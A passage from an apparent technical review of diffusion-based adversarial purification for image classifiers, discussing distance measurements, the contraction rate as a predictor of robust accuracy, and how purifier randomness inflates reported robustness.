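Here γ grows with the amount of noise that the purifier adds. C₁ is a positive constant that depends on the number of pixels and the chosen probability, and C₂ is an assumed limit on the output of the denoising network. The right-hand side is never smaller than the length of the attack, and equals it only when γ = 0, meaning the purifier does nothing. The theorem therefore limits how far the output can drift from the clean image, but cannot show that purification brings an image closer.

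They used the bound to argue against adding too much noise, because the limit on the drift rises with γ.

### Diffusion purifiers move images further away

Liu and Wei tested the hypothesis on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They attacked each image with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 and measured the attacked image's distance from the clean one before and after purification. They used three kinds of purifier. The DDPM version adds noise in 100 steps and removes it in 100 more, with fresh randomness at every step. The reverse-only version skips the noise-adding stage. DDIM denoises without fresh randomness.

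| Purifier | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.077 → 3.641 | 0.031 → 0.316 | 0.965 → 0.796 |
| reverse-only | 1.149 → 3.078 | 0.031 → 0.270 | 0.965 → 0.837 |
| DDIM | 1.080 → 2.810 | 0.031 → 0.242 | 0.964 → 0.869 |

All three purifiers moved the images further from the clean ones. The ℓ2 distance grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3.4, which took it well beyond the 1.74 that the budget allows an attacker. With DDPM, the largest change to any single value was about ten times the budget.

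The result did not depend on the attack. With the DDPM purifier, adversarial images made with BPDA, BPDA with EOT, PGD and PGD with EOT started at distances between 1.03 and 1.19 from the clean images and ended between 3.6 and 3.7. On 200 ImageNet images at ε = 4/255, the distance rose from about 3.5 to 17.7 under BPDA and from about 3.8 to 17.7 under BPDA with EOT. Liu and Wei lacked the resources to run full PGD on ImageNet, so the ImageNet evidence comes from attacks with approximate gradients.

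The intermediate steps help explain why the purifier seems to restore the image despite these numbers. On CIFAR-10, adding noise increased the PGD images' distance from the clean ones from about 1.1 to 9.0, and denoising reduced it to 3.6. Denoising does move the image towards the original, but leaves it much further away than the adversarial image was before purification.

As a control, Liu and Wei replaced the attack with uniform random noise. At the same budget the distance rose from 1.004 to 3.598, almost exactly as it had for PGD. The final distance therefore depends mainly on the purifier and hardly at all on whether anyone attacked the image. With stronger noise the purifier began to reduce the distance:

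| Uniform noise, largest change per value | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.004 | 3.598 |
| 32/255 | 4.015 | 3.823 |
| 64/255 | 8.030 | 5.258 |
| 128/255 | 16.051 | 9.307 |

(Liu and Wei's table labels the middle two rows 16/255 and 32/255, but the starting distances fit the levels given here, which their text also uses.) The purifier itself changes an image by a distance of about 3.6, so it can bring an attacked image closer to the clean one only if the image starts further away than that. An attack within the usual budget never moves an image that far.

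These changes reduce the classifier's accuracy only modestly. It labelled 94.8% of the clean images correctly without a purifier and about 86% after DDPM purification. Under PGD it labelled 71.9% of the purified images correctly, but much of that accuracy comes from the purifier's randomness rather than from removing the attack. The accuracy on purified clean images is more reliable evidence that an image can move a long way and still be labelled correctly, because no attacker's gradients are involved.

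The experiment rules out attraction as an explanation of robustness at these budgets, but the purifier may still remove the perturbation. In the notation of the previous section, the total error T is about 3.6, and the control suggests that the reconstruction error R is about the same. By the triangle inequality, the surviving perturbation S could then be anywhere from almost 0 to about 7.2. Narrowing this range requires measuring S directly, which is also necessary for computing the contraction rate.

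Liu and Wei take the fall in SSIM as evidence that the purified images look less like the originals. They are probably right, since the adversarial images were almost indistinguishable from the originals to begin with. But SSIM is sensitive to small shifts, so the score cannot show how much difference a person would notice.

### Closeness of whole collections, and of meaning

A second hypothesis concerns the collection of purified images instead of each image separately. Liu and Wei call it "distribution alignment": after purification, the distribution of adversarial images lies closer to that of clean images. They express it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

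D_KL[ p(g(x′)), p(x) ] ≤ D_KL[ p(x′), p(x) ]

The idea goes back to another theorem by Nie and colleagues. They proved that, for any attack, if the same process adds noise to clean and adversarial images, the KL divergence between the two collections falls steadily as the noise increases. But the theorem covers noisy images, before the purifier has denoised them, and the divergence would also approach zero if the noise completely obscured every image. Making adversarial images hard to tell apart from clean ones doesn't help if the noise also removes the content that determines the label.

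Liu and Wei tested the hypothesis with FID and found that purification reduced the FID between the adversarial and clean images, as predicted. They then asked whether purifiers with a lower FID were also more robust. The table shows some of their settings. The number of steps controls how strongly the purifier acts. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions, and the distance between two images in its feature space roughly measures how much they differ in meaning. They measured robust accuracy against an attacker that knew the random choices the purifier would make.

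| Purifier and steps | FID to clean images | Change in CLIP distance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, 20 | 0.198 | −0.025 | 1.0% |
| DDPM, 50 | 0.154 | −0.008 | 8.6% |
| DDPM, 150 | 0.139 | +0.033 | 35.3% |
| reverse-only, 20 | 0.150 | −0.036 | 3.5% |
| reverse-only, 50 | 0.161 | −0.010 | 18.5% |
| reverse-only, 150 | 0.201 | +0.027 | 43.0% |
| DDIM, 20 | 0.225 | −0.033 | 0.4% |
| DDIM, 50 | 0.179 | −0.020 | 2.2% |
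| DDIM, 150 | 0.148 | +0.013 | 15.6% |

For DDPM, FID fell as robust accuracy rose, which fits the hypothesis. But when the reverse-only purifier went from 20 steps to 150, its FID rose by a third while its robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. The most robust setting in the table has one of the highest FIDs. Liu and Wei computed FID from 768 features instead of the usual 2,048 because they had few images, so the values are not comparable with those in other papers. Comparisons within the table are mostly unaffected, though small differences between settings may be noise.

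The CLIP distances are further evidence against the idea. Purification with 20 steps brought the images closer in meaning to the clean ones than the adversarial images had been, but robust accuracy was close to zero. With 150 steps, the purified images were further away than the adversarial ones, and each purifier reached its highest robust accuracy. Liu and Wei conclude only that there is no consistent relationship. For each purifier in the table, robustness increased with distance in meaning, presumably because stronger purification alters both the perturbation and the content. This pattern does not hold between purifiers, since reverse-only with 50 steps was more robust than DDIM with 150 but left the images closer in meaning to the clean ones.

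FID did fall, so the literal inequality holds, but the further claim that the size of the fall explains the defence's robustness does not.

### Holding the output near the input

If stronger purification changes the content, a designer may want to keep the output close to the picture that came in. Guided purifiers do this. The best known is GDMP, a guided diffusion model that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022. Song, Lai and colleagues, in *MimicDiffusion*, describe how the guidance works. At every denoising step, the purifier makes an estimate x̂ of the finished image. It then adjusts its course by

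−R · ∇ d(x̂, x′)

where R sets the strength of the pull and d is the squared ℓ2 distance. The purifier has only the adversarial image x′ to aim at, because the clean image is unknown.

Song and colleagues object that the guidance reintroduces the attack. The adversarial image is x′ = x + φ, where φ is the perturbation, so the gradient of the squared distance with respect to the estimate x̂ is 2(x̂ − x − φ), which includes the perturbation at every step. The distance is smallest when x̂ equals x′, so the guidance always pulls the estimate toward the adversarial image rather than the clean one. Keeping the output near the input therefore protects the perturbation along with the content.

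The purifier MimicDiffusion keeps the guidance but uses the ℓ1 distance, whose gradient for each pixel value is +1 or −1, depending on whether the estimate is above or below the target. Suppose that a value is 0.50 in the clean image and 0.53 in the adversarial one. If the estimate is 0.70, it is above both targets, so the gradient is +1 either way and the perturbation has no influence. With the squared distance, the two gradients would be 0.40 and 0.34. But if the estimate is 0.52, the clean image gives +1 and the adversarial image gives −1, so the guidance pushes the estimate away from the clean value.

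The method therefore works as intended only while every value of the estimate differs from the clean value by more than the size of the perturbation. This condition becomes harder to meet as the estimate improves. If an estimate were at a distance of 3.6 from a CIFAR-10 image and its errors followed a bell curve, more than a third of its values would already be within 8/255 of the clean ones.

Song and colleagues deal with this in two ways. They start from pure noise and apply the guidance only in the middle of the denoising process, switching it off for the last fifth of the steps. They also enlarge both images fourfold by bicubic interpolation before comparing them, to increase the distance. The enlargement is less convincing. Bicubic interpolation computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of its neighbours, so the total distance grows because there are many more values, but the individual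 differences, which the argument depends on, don't generally get larger.

They report an average robust accuracy of 92.67% on CIFAR-10, 18.49 percentage points above earlier methods. For the white-box attacks, they computed gradients by the method Nie and colleagues used for DiffPure. Liu and Wei note that such approximations weaken attacks on diffusion purifiers, so the high accuracy is poor evidence that the change of distance solved the problem. The objection to the squared distance is algebraic and doesn't depend on that result. However, the algebra alone cannot show how much of the perturbation reaches the final image, because the denoising network also acts at each step and may remove what the guidance puts back.

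### Reconstruction distance as a sign of attack

A purifier can also use distance from the input in the opposite way, as a sign that something is wrong with the image. *Universal Adversarial Purification with DDIM Metric Loss for Stable Diffusion* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports a large difference between clean and attacked images. The attacks target Stable Diffusion, an image generator, rather than classifiers. They alter photographs so that fine-tuning the generator on them, for example to produce new pictures of a particular person, gives poor results.

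The test runs the generator's denoising process backwards, from the image towards noise, and then forwards again to rebuild the image. The average distance between the input and the rebuilt version was 0.004 for clean images. For attacked images, it was 0.034 with Anti-DreamBooth, 0.669 with PID and 0.056 with MIST. The paper calls these ℓ2 distances, but they are much too small to be ℓ2 lengths for images of 512 by 512 pixels and are probably averages of squared differences.

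Zheng and colleagues built a purifier on this finding. It adjusts the image's internal representation until the distance between the rebuilt version and the input falls to 0.004, the average for 1,000 clean images. They then fine-tuned the generator on the purified photographs and scored how well the generated faces matched the real person. Against Anti-DreamBooth, the score rose from 0.40 without purification to 0.62, compared with 0.63 for clean photographs.

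The threshold had to be precise. In a test where half of the photographs were clean, stopping at 0.004 gave a score of 0.63, but stopping at 0.005 gave 0.28. An image could be nearly as easy to rebuild as a clean one and still keep most of the attack's effect.

Zheng and colleagues' proof that adversarial images have a large reconstruction distance assumes that these images noticeably change the diffusion model's own predictions of the noise. That is reasonable for attacks on a diffusion model, but an attack on a classifier does not have to change the purifier's predictions. In Liu and Wei's experiments, PGD images and images with random noise ended up almost equally far from the clean ones. The measure also compares the rebuilt image with the input, not with the clean image, so a low value does not confirm that the purifier has recovered the original. An attacker who knew about the test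 could look for perturbations that keep the reconstruction distance low, and the attacks in the paper were not designed to do that.

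## How much of a perturbation survives the defence

A diffusion purifier moves attacked and unattacked images about equally far, so the distance to the clean image gives almost no information about the attack. The length of the surviving perturbation, which is the distance between g(x) and g(x′), is more useful. Of the distances Liu and Wei tried, it tracked robust accuracy most consistently.

### The contraction rate

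Let δ be the perturbation, so that x′ = x + δ, and let g_ξ be the defence run with the random seed ξ. The seed stays fixed, so the defence makes the same random choices for both images. For a small perturbation, the first-order Taylor expansion around the clean image is

g_ξ(x + δ) ≈ g_ξ(x) + J δ

The first term on the right is the defended clean image. J is the Jacobian, a table that gives the change in each output value per unit change in each input value. Jδ therefore approximates the surviving perturbation, with an error that becomes negligible as δ shrinks.

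The contraction rate for one perturbation is the length of what comes out divided by the length of what went in:

ρ(x, δ) = ‖g_ξ(x + δ) − g_ξ(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ ≈ ‖Jδ‖ / ‖δ‖

Both lengths are ℓ2 distances. A rate of 0 means that the perturbation has vanished, a rate of 1 that it is as long as before, and a rate above 1 that the defence has amplified it. In the invented four-pixel example, defence A had a rate of 0. Defences B and C both had a rate of 1, even though C's total error was zero.

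The rate depends on the perturbation. To get one number for a defence, Liu and Wei average over random noise:

ρ̄ = average of ρ(x, δ) over random δ

They call this the expected compression rate, and all the rates they report below are averages of this kind.

### How to measure it

The procedure needs only two runs of the defence for each measurement:

1. Choose a clean image x and fix the random seed for every step of the defence, including any step that adds noise.
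2. Run the defence on x and keep the output g(x).
3. Make a perturbed copy x + δ by adding to each pixel value a random number drawn uniformly from −ε to ε.
4. Run the defence on the copy with the same seeds.
5. Divide the ℓ2 distance between the two outputs by the ℓ2 distance between the two inputs.
6. Repeat with other noise and other images, and average the results.

In step 1, setting a single seed at the start is not always enough. Liu and Wei computed a separate seed for every batch and purifier step, so the noise differed between steps but was identical whenever the same batch was purified again.

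The procedure requires no classifier and no gradients, so gradient masking cannot distort the result. Subtracting the two outputs gives Jδ directly, without computing J, which has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image.

The size of the noise should not affect the rate as long as the Taylor expansion holds. Liu and Wei checked this on CIFAR-10 with a DDPM purifier. The average rate was 0.230 for noise of up to 2/255 per value, 0.231 for 8/255, 0.239 for 16/255 and 0.268 for 32/255, where the approximation begins to fail. Three random seeds gave rates between 0.2306 and 0.2312. Uniform noise is more likely to point in some directions than others, but they found that this made a negligible difference for small ε.

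A related measurement gave a similar result. Researchers purified 50 noisy copies of each of 50 CIFAR-10 images with a fixed seed and measured how far the copies lay from their common centre. Purification reduced the average distance from 1.004 to 0.241, a ratio of 0.240.

From these figures, the surviving perturbation is about 0.23 for random noise within the usual budget. With only the distance to the clean image, the triangle inequality allowed anything from almost 0 to about 7.2. The purifier moves the image a long way, but it moves the clean image and its noisy copy to nearly the same place.

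### The rate and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Liu and Wei varied the diffusion time t, the number of steps for which the purifier runs, and compared the rate with robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The attacker again knew the purifier's random choices. For the DDPM purifier, three of the settings were:

| Diffusion time t | Contraction rate | Robust accuracy | Rate × 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% | 4.42/255 |
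| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% | 1.85/255 |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% | 1.61/255 |

At t = 10 the purifier removes almost half the length of a random perturbation, yet practically every attack succeeds. Reducing the fraction of the length that survives from 0.552 to 0.231 raises robust accuracy by 23.6 percentage points. A further reduction to 0.201 adds another 11.6 points, a gain about five times as large per unit of reduction.

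The relationship also held across different samplers, the rules by which the purifier denoises. At t = 100, robust accuracy was 34.9% for the reverse-only purifier, 23.7% for DDPM and 10.9% for DDIM, and accuracy was higher where the rate was lower. FID had not been consistently related to accuracy.

### From a rate to a predicted accuracy

Plotted against the contraction rate, robust accuracy follows a sigmoid, a curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Liu and Wei explain the shape by how easily the undefended classifier is fooled. For each image there is a smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's label. Call its size m(x), measured like the budget as the largest change to any pixel value. Without a defence, an image survives a perfect attack only if m(x) is larger than ε. If the defence shortens every perturbation by the factor ρ̄, the attacker's budget is in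 effect ρ̄ · ε by the time the perturbation reaches the classifier, so

robust accuracy ≈ share of images with m(x) > ρ̄ · ε

For most images, m(x) is near the middle of its range. When the effective budget is far above these values, reducing it somewhat saves hardly any images. As the budget passes through them, each small reduction saves many. Once it is below them, few images are left to save.

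For the DDPM purifier at t = 100, the rate of 0.231 reduces a budget of 8/255 to about 1.85/255 at the classifier. The classifier was trained without protection against attacks, and changes of 8/255 fool it on almost every image. Changes of 1.85/255 still fool it on most images, and the share it classifies correctly is the robust accuracy. On this account, raising t from 100 to 150 helped the images whose smallest harmful perturbation lies between 1.61/255 and 1.85/255, which would be roughly an eighth of the test set.

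The conversion to 1.85/255 is a simplification, because the rate compares ℓ2 lengths and the budget is an ℓ∞ limit. In ℓ2 terms, the longest perturbation allowed on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 1.74 to 0.40. A length of 0.40 corresponds to 1.85/255 per value only if the surviving perturbation is spread evenly over the image. If the purifier concentrates it in a few places, some values may change by much more.

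The account lets a researcher predict robust accuracy without attacking the purifier. Liu and Wei compared their predictions with the results of PGD attacks using full gradients:

| Purifier | Predicted | Measured | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 26.0% | 23.7% | +2.3 |
| reverse-only | 40.9% | 34.9% | +6.0 |
| DDIM | 10.6% | 10.9% | −0.3 |

The predictions rank the three purifiers correctly and are close for two of them. Some error is unavoidable because the curve is steep. Between t = 100 and t = 150, a difference of 0.01 in the rate corresponds to about 4 points of accuracy, and the two ways of measuring the DDPM rate already differ by nearly that much (0.231 and 0.240). The rate of 0.231 is also an average, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If this is the spread between images, effective budgets of 1.5/255 and 2.2/255 are both common in the same test set.

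The account holds only if the classifier is also about as hard to fool near g(x) as near x. This is a strong assumption, since the purifier has moved the image a long way and about one defended clean image in seven already gets the wrong label.

### The ImageNet predictions

Liu and Wei did not run full PGD attacks on ImageNet, so the robust accuracies they derive from the contraction rate on that dataset are predictions. They predict 42.2% for DDPM sampling at ε = 4/255. No other group appears to have published a test of this prediction.

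Another experiment in their study partly checks this prediction. They attacked an ImageNet purifier with BPDA while holding its random choices fixed, and 29.5% of the images were still classified correctly, 12.7 points below the prediction. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because accuracy on unattacked images was 68.5% in the BPDA experiment and 73.6% in the setting used for the prediction. But scaling the prediction down in proportion would only reduce it to about 39%. BPDA also relies on approximate gradients, so a better attack could lower the measured accuracy further and widen the gap. The ImageNet prediction is therefore probably too optimistic, but measuring by how much would require an attack with full gradients in the same setting.

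### Why most perturbations shrink

Liu and Wei start their explanation of the contraction from the observation that natural images occupy a very small part of the space of possible pixel values. Researchers often picture this part as a thin, curved surface called the image manifold. Moving along the surface turns one plausible picture into another, for instance by changing the shape of an ear. Moving in almost any other direction leads off the surface and adds something like grain, which natural photographs don't contain.

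A diffusion model learns to estimate the score, the direction in which an image would become more probable fastest. Each denoising step moves the image a little way in that direction. Liu and Wei work out the consequences for a simple case in which images follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The score is then −Σ⁻¹(x − μ), and a step of size h gives

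g(x) = x − h Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Subtracting the result for x from the result for x + δ removes μ and leaves (I − hΣ⁻¹)δ, where I is the identity matrix. Along a direction in which the images have variance σ², the perturbation is multiplied by

1 − h / σ²

Images vary a lot along the manifold, so σ² is large there and the factor is close to 1. Off the manifold, σ² is small and the factor is well below 1. An unusual value in a direction where images hardly vary is probably noise, so the model corrects it strongly. The model barely changes the same value in a direction where images vary widely, because it is normal there.

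Their simulation uses 3,072 dimensions, 40 of them along the manifold, with h = 0.001 and 100 steps. They list the spread as a standard deviation of 1.0 along the manifold and 0.01 off it. With those numbers the off-manifold factor would be 1 − 10 = −9, and perturbations would grow ninefold at every step, so the 0.01 is presumably a variance. On that reading, the formula gives:

| Perturbation | Left after one step | Left after 100 steps |
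|---|---|---|
| along the manifold (40 directions) | 99.9% | 90.5% |
| off the manifold (3,032 directions) | 90% | less than 0.003% |
| random, spread over all directions | 90.1% | 10.3% |

Random noise shrinks because nearly 99% of the directions lead off the manifold. Liu and Wei point out that in a single step it shrinks at almost the same rate as an off-manifold perturbation, and the table confirms this (they keep 90.1% and 90% of their length). After 100 steps the two are no longer close, because the off-manifold part of the noise has vanished and the 10.3% that remains comes from the small share that lay along the manifold. A perturbation entirely along the manifold would keep 90.5% of its length, almost nine times as much.

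Real images don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but Liu and Wei derive a similar formula for an actual diffusion purifier. When the purifier adds the same noise to the clean image and the perturbed one, the difference between them stays almost the same, so the contraction must come from the denoising steps. Each of those steps multiplies a perturbation by approximately

κ (1 − γλ)

where κ is slightly above 1, γ is a small number set by the noise schedule, and λ measures how strongly the network's estimate of the noise reacts to a change in that direction. If the network recognises the change as noise, λ is large and the step removes part of it. If the change looks like content, λ is close to zero and the change survives.

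### Zero contraction rate, no usable images

Suppose a defence ignores its input and always returns the same photograph of a frog. Since g(x) and g(x′) are identical, its contraction rate is zero, and no attack can change its output. On the CIFAR-10 test set, which has ten classes of equal size, the classifier would be right 10% of the time with or without an attack. Papers that report a contraction rate should therefore also report the accuracy on g(x), which is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

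Diffusion purifiers approach this extreme when they run for too long. Liu and Wei found that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the diffusion time increased, because the purifier turned more and more images into members of another class. The contraction rate also fell steadily for the purifier that adds noise first. For the reverse-only purifier, the rate fell up to about 200 steps, rose between 200 and 700, and fell again towards 1,000, but by then accuracy on clean images was too low for the extra contraction to help much.

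The Gaussian account shows why the two quantities trade off against each other. Differences between pictures, such as those between a cat and a dog, lie in the directions along the manifold. A purifier that shrank these directions as strongly as the rest would lower its contraction rate further, but only by making different pictures look alike.

### What an average over random noise can hide

An attacker doesn't choose a perturbation at random. For any Jacobian there are N perpendicular directions, each of which the defence stretches or shrinks by its own factor s₁, s₂, …, s_N. For random noise, the average rate is approximately

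ρ̄ ≈ √( (s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²) / N )

A single direction among thousands has almost no influence on this average. If a defence for CIFAR-10 images shrank perturbations to 0.231 of their length in every direction but one, and left that one of the 3,072 untouched, the average would rise only from 0.2310 to 0.2317, which is about as much as Liu and Wei's results vary between random seeds. But if an attacker found that direction, and a perturbation in it fooled the classifier, the defence would not weaken the attack.

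A defence that erased 2,908 directions completely and left the other 164 untouched would also have an average rate of 0.231. The Gaussian account predicts that a few directions survive almost in full, which suggests that real purifiers are closer to this pattern than to uniform shrinkage.

The only evidence on whether adversarial perturbations shrink less than random ones is indirect and comes from the accuracies. The CIFAR-10 predictions were too high for DDPM and the reverse-only purifier but almost exact for DDIM, and the ImageNet prediction was probably too high. Predictions would be too high if PGD finds directions that shrink less than average, but they could also be too high if the classifier does not behave around g(x) as assumed.

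Some harmful perturbations evidently pass through many different purifiers, and a measurement with random noise would be unlikely to reveal them. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built adversarial images against one DDIM purifier and passed them unchanged through other defences, including filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion purifiers. At ε = 4/255, the images fooled the classifier 80.4% of the time on average, counting only images that every system had labelled correctly before the attack. Part of this success may be due to the classifier, which was the same behind every purifier. But the classifier cannot be the whole explanation, since attacks built against weak purifiers transferred poorly to the stronger diffusion ones.

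In *DiffBreak* (2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue that an attack using gradients through the whole pipeline acts mainly on the diffusion model rather than the classifier, steering this purifier towards outputs that the classifier gets wrong. If they are right, the perturbations that matter most are those to which the purifier responds unusually strongly, and an average over random directions represents these worst.

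A researcher can also measure the contraction rate for adversarial perturbations by replacing the random noise in step 3 with the perturbation an attack produces. This would show directly whether adversarial perturbations shrink less than random noise. But the result would depend on the quality of the attack, since a poor one might miss the direction that survives best. Reporting both rates would at least show how far apart they are.

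### How far the evidence extends

The evidence linking contraction to robust accuracy comes only from Liu and Wei. They used one classifier for each dataset, a WideResNet-28-10 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet test images. The three CIFAR-10 purifiers are also not fully independent, because they run the same kind of diffusion model in different ways. The minimum-perturbation explanation suggests that the curve should change with the classifier. A network trained on adversarial images has larger minimum perturbations, so it should have higher robust accuracy at the same contraction rate. A curve measured on one classifier therefore can't be used for another without checking.

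No other group seems to have repeated the measurement, but some related results are consistent with it. Wang and colleagues also describe purifiers as suppressing or redirecting small perturbations rather than restoring the clean image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these purifiers owe most of their apparent robustness to randomness and may have only a limited ability to remove perturbations. For a purifier with fixed random choices, Liu and Wei report a robust accuracy of 23.7% and cite a figure of 16.8% from that paper. Both are far below the accuracies reported for purifiers with changing random choices, so a second group's results support the finding that purification by itself gives modest protection. The 2024 paper did not test the contraction rate, whose value as a predictor still needs an independent check on other classifiers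 and other kinds of defence.

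## Randomised defences: scattered outputs and misdirected attacks

All the contraction rates above come from purifiers with fixed random choices. In normal use, a diffusion purifier draws fresh noise on every run, so it can turn one input into many different outputs. This scatter can make it hard to see in a distance measurement how much of the perturbation survives. It also misdirects attacks, because the attacker computes gradients for noise that the purifier will not use again.

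### One purifier, two opposite measurements

Liu and Wei measured the scatter with the same clouds of noisy CIFAR-10 images. With a fixed seed, the purifier had shrunk their average ℓ2 distance from 1.004 to 0.241. With a new seed for every run, the distance grew to 3.282. It was almost the same when every input was the same clean image, so nearly all of the spread came from the purifier. The purifier's noise contributed about 170 times as much variance as the differences between inputs.

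They also compared the directions in which the purifier moved the images. The average correlation between these directions was only 0.22 for one image under different seeds, but 0.93 for different noisy copies under one seed.

A correlation of 0.22 implies that roughly a fifth of the squared reconstruction error is common to all seeds and the rest varies randomly between them. Averaging many purified versions of an image would therefore reduce the distance to the clean image from about 3.6 to about 1.7, which is still larger than the distance for a typical PGD image, 1.08.

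If a researcher doesn't match the seeds, the measured contraction rate will be far too high. Two outputs that each lie 3.282 from a common centre in unrelated directions are about 3.282 · √2, or 4.6, apart. Dividing by the input distance of 1.004 gives an apparent rate of 4.6, while the rate with matched seeds is about 0.23. The purifier would seem to amplify perturbations, although two runs on the same picture would also be about 4.6 apart. Averaging each picture's outputs before subtracting them would eventually remove the scatter, but even reducing it to the size of the surviving perturbation would take about 400 runs per picture.

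### Attacks aimed at the wrong noise

A PGD attacker computes gradients using different noise from the noise that the purifier later draws for the finished adversarial image. Liu and Wei compare this to a transfer attack, in which the attacker builds adversarial images on one model and uses them against another.

EOT only partly solves this problem. The attacker follows the gradient of the purifier's average behaviour, but the purifier processes the image only once, with one draw of noise. Liu and Wei therefore classify EOT as a transfer attack too, from the average system to a single instance of it.

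To measure the mismatch, they generated perturbations with different attacks and computed the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 means two perturbations point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

| Perturbations compared | Mean correlation | Approximate angle |
|---|---|---|
| PGD for one fixed seed, PGD for another | 0.08 | 85° |
| PGD with EOT, PGD for the seed used in the test | 0.17 | 80° |

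Two random directions in CIFAR-10 image space typically have a correlation of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the attacks are related, but only weakly. EOT doubles the correlation, but the resulting attack is still nearly perpendicular to the one computed with the seed known.

Liu and Wei used 15 samples for each EOT step and suggest that many more would improve the alignment, but the improvement probably has a limit. If the perturbations for any two seeds have a correlation of about 0.08, the average of infinitely many of them has a correlation of √0.08, or about 0.28, with each one. An EOT attack that found this average exactly would still be more than 70° away from the best direction for a particular seed.

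An attack can be strong despite a low correlation, because an image can have several harmful directions. Liu and Wei therefore also tested directly whether perturbations built for one fixed seed transfer to another. These perturbations left 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on ImageNet, while ordinary attacks on the purifier with fresh noise left 71.9% and 63.7%. The ordinary attacks probably did slightly better because they used new noise at each of their 40 steps and so averaged over some of it.

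### The hyperspherical-cap model

Liu and Wei explain the importance of direction with a geometric model. All perturbations of one length form a sphere around the clean image. Suppose that there is a single harmful direction, and that the label changes as soon as a perturbation reaches a distance γ along it. Movement in any perpendicular direction has no effect. A flat cut through the sphere at distance γ then separates the harmless perturbations from the harmful ones, which form a cap around the harmful direction, like the Arctic on a globe. A perturbation δ at an angle θ to that direction fools the classifier if

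‖δ‖ · cos θ > γ

For example, if the perturbation has length 1.1 and γ is 0.4, the attack succeeds at any angle up to about 69° from the harmful direction. An attack with a correlation of 0.17 moves the image only 1.1 · 0.17, or about 0.19, along that direction, so it fails. It would succeed only on images with γ below 0.19.

If the model is right, accuracy should fall suddenly as a perturbation turns from a random direction towards the harmful one. Liu and Wei tested this on the undefended classifier with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 100 random directions for each image and keeping the perturbation's length constant. On average, accuracy dropped from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the turn. It fell more gradually for a small group of images already close to a decision boundary.

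The evidence for purifiers is less complete. Attacks with a higher correlation to the fixed-seed attack reduced accuracy more, as the model predicts. But every attack on the purifier with fresh noise had a correlation below about 0.2, leaving no real attacks between that value and the fixed-seed attack. Liu and Wei filled the gap with mixtures of the fixed-seed perturbation and random noise. At the same correlation, real attacks did more damage than the mixtures. Liu and Wei attribute the difference to curved decision boundaries, which the model's flat cut leaves out. The real attacks may also have reached other caps.

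### Robust accuracy with free and fixed seeds

To remove the mismatch, Liu and Wei used the same noise when they built the attack and when they tested it.

| Dataset and attack | Fresh noise | Fresh noise, attack with EOT | Same noise in attack and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD, ε = 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, BPDA, ε = 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Fixing the noise barely affected accuracy on clean images, which stayed at about 86% on CIFAR-10 and between 67% and 69% on ImageNet. They split the result for fresh noise into two parts:

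robust accuracy = genuine robustness + randomness residual

The genuine part of the accuracy is the accuracy with fixed noise, which the contraction rate predicts. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the accuracy of 71.9% splits into a genuine part of 23.7 points and a residual of 48.2. On ImageNet, 63.7% splits into 29.5 and 34.2 points, although BPDA's approximate gradients probably make the genuine part look too large. The residual also depends on the attack, and EOT reduces it to 35.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 29.5 on ImageNet.

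*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* reached a similar result by revealing the noise to the attacker one stage at a time. The DDIM purifier, which denoises without fresh randomness, lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the noise added beforehand. The DDPM purifier kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise added during denoising. This counts against the explanation that the initial noise washes out the perturbation, because the purifiers added that noise in every test but gave little protection once the attacker knew all the noise they used.

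### Whether the residual is gradient masking

Liu and Wei describe the whole residual as gradient masking, which is more than their results show. With a randomised purifier, an image may fool the classifier under one seed but not another, and there may be no image within the budget that fools it under most seeds. In that case, the attack would fail even with accurate gradients.

The cap model shows how this could happen. Suppose a purifier has 100 equally likely seeds, each with its own harmful direction, all perpendicular to one another. To fool the classifier under a given seed, a perturbation needs a component of at least half its length in that seed's direction. An attacker who knows the seed always succeeds, but one who doesn't can fool the classifier under at most 4 of the 100 seeds, because four components of one half use up the full length (4 · 0.5² = 1). Better gradients would not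 raise this limit.

An attacker who sees the noise before choosing a perturbation can always do at least as well as one who doesn't. If the fixed-seed attack is close to perfect, its result is therefore a lower bound on accuracy against an attacker who submits one image without knowing the seed. The EOT result is an upper bound, since a better attack might exist. For Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 purifier, this puts the true accuracy against such an attacker between 23.7% and 59.3%. The residual is masking only to the extent that a better attack could remove it without knowing the seed.

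*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* treats randomness as a possible strength. It recommends improving purifiers by training them to remove adversarial perturbations and by making the attacker's gradients vary more between runs.

### Re-evaluations of DiffPure

DiffPure's published accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell in several steps. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% at ε = 8/255. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation.

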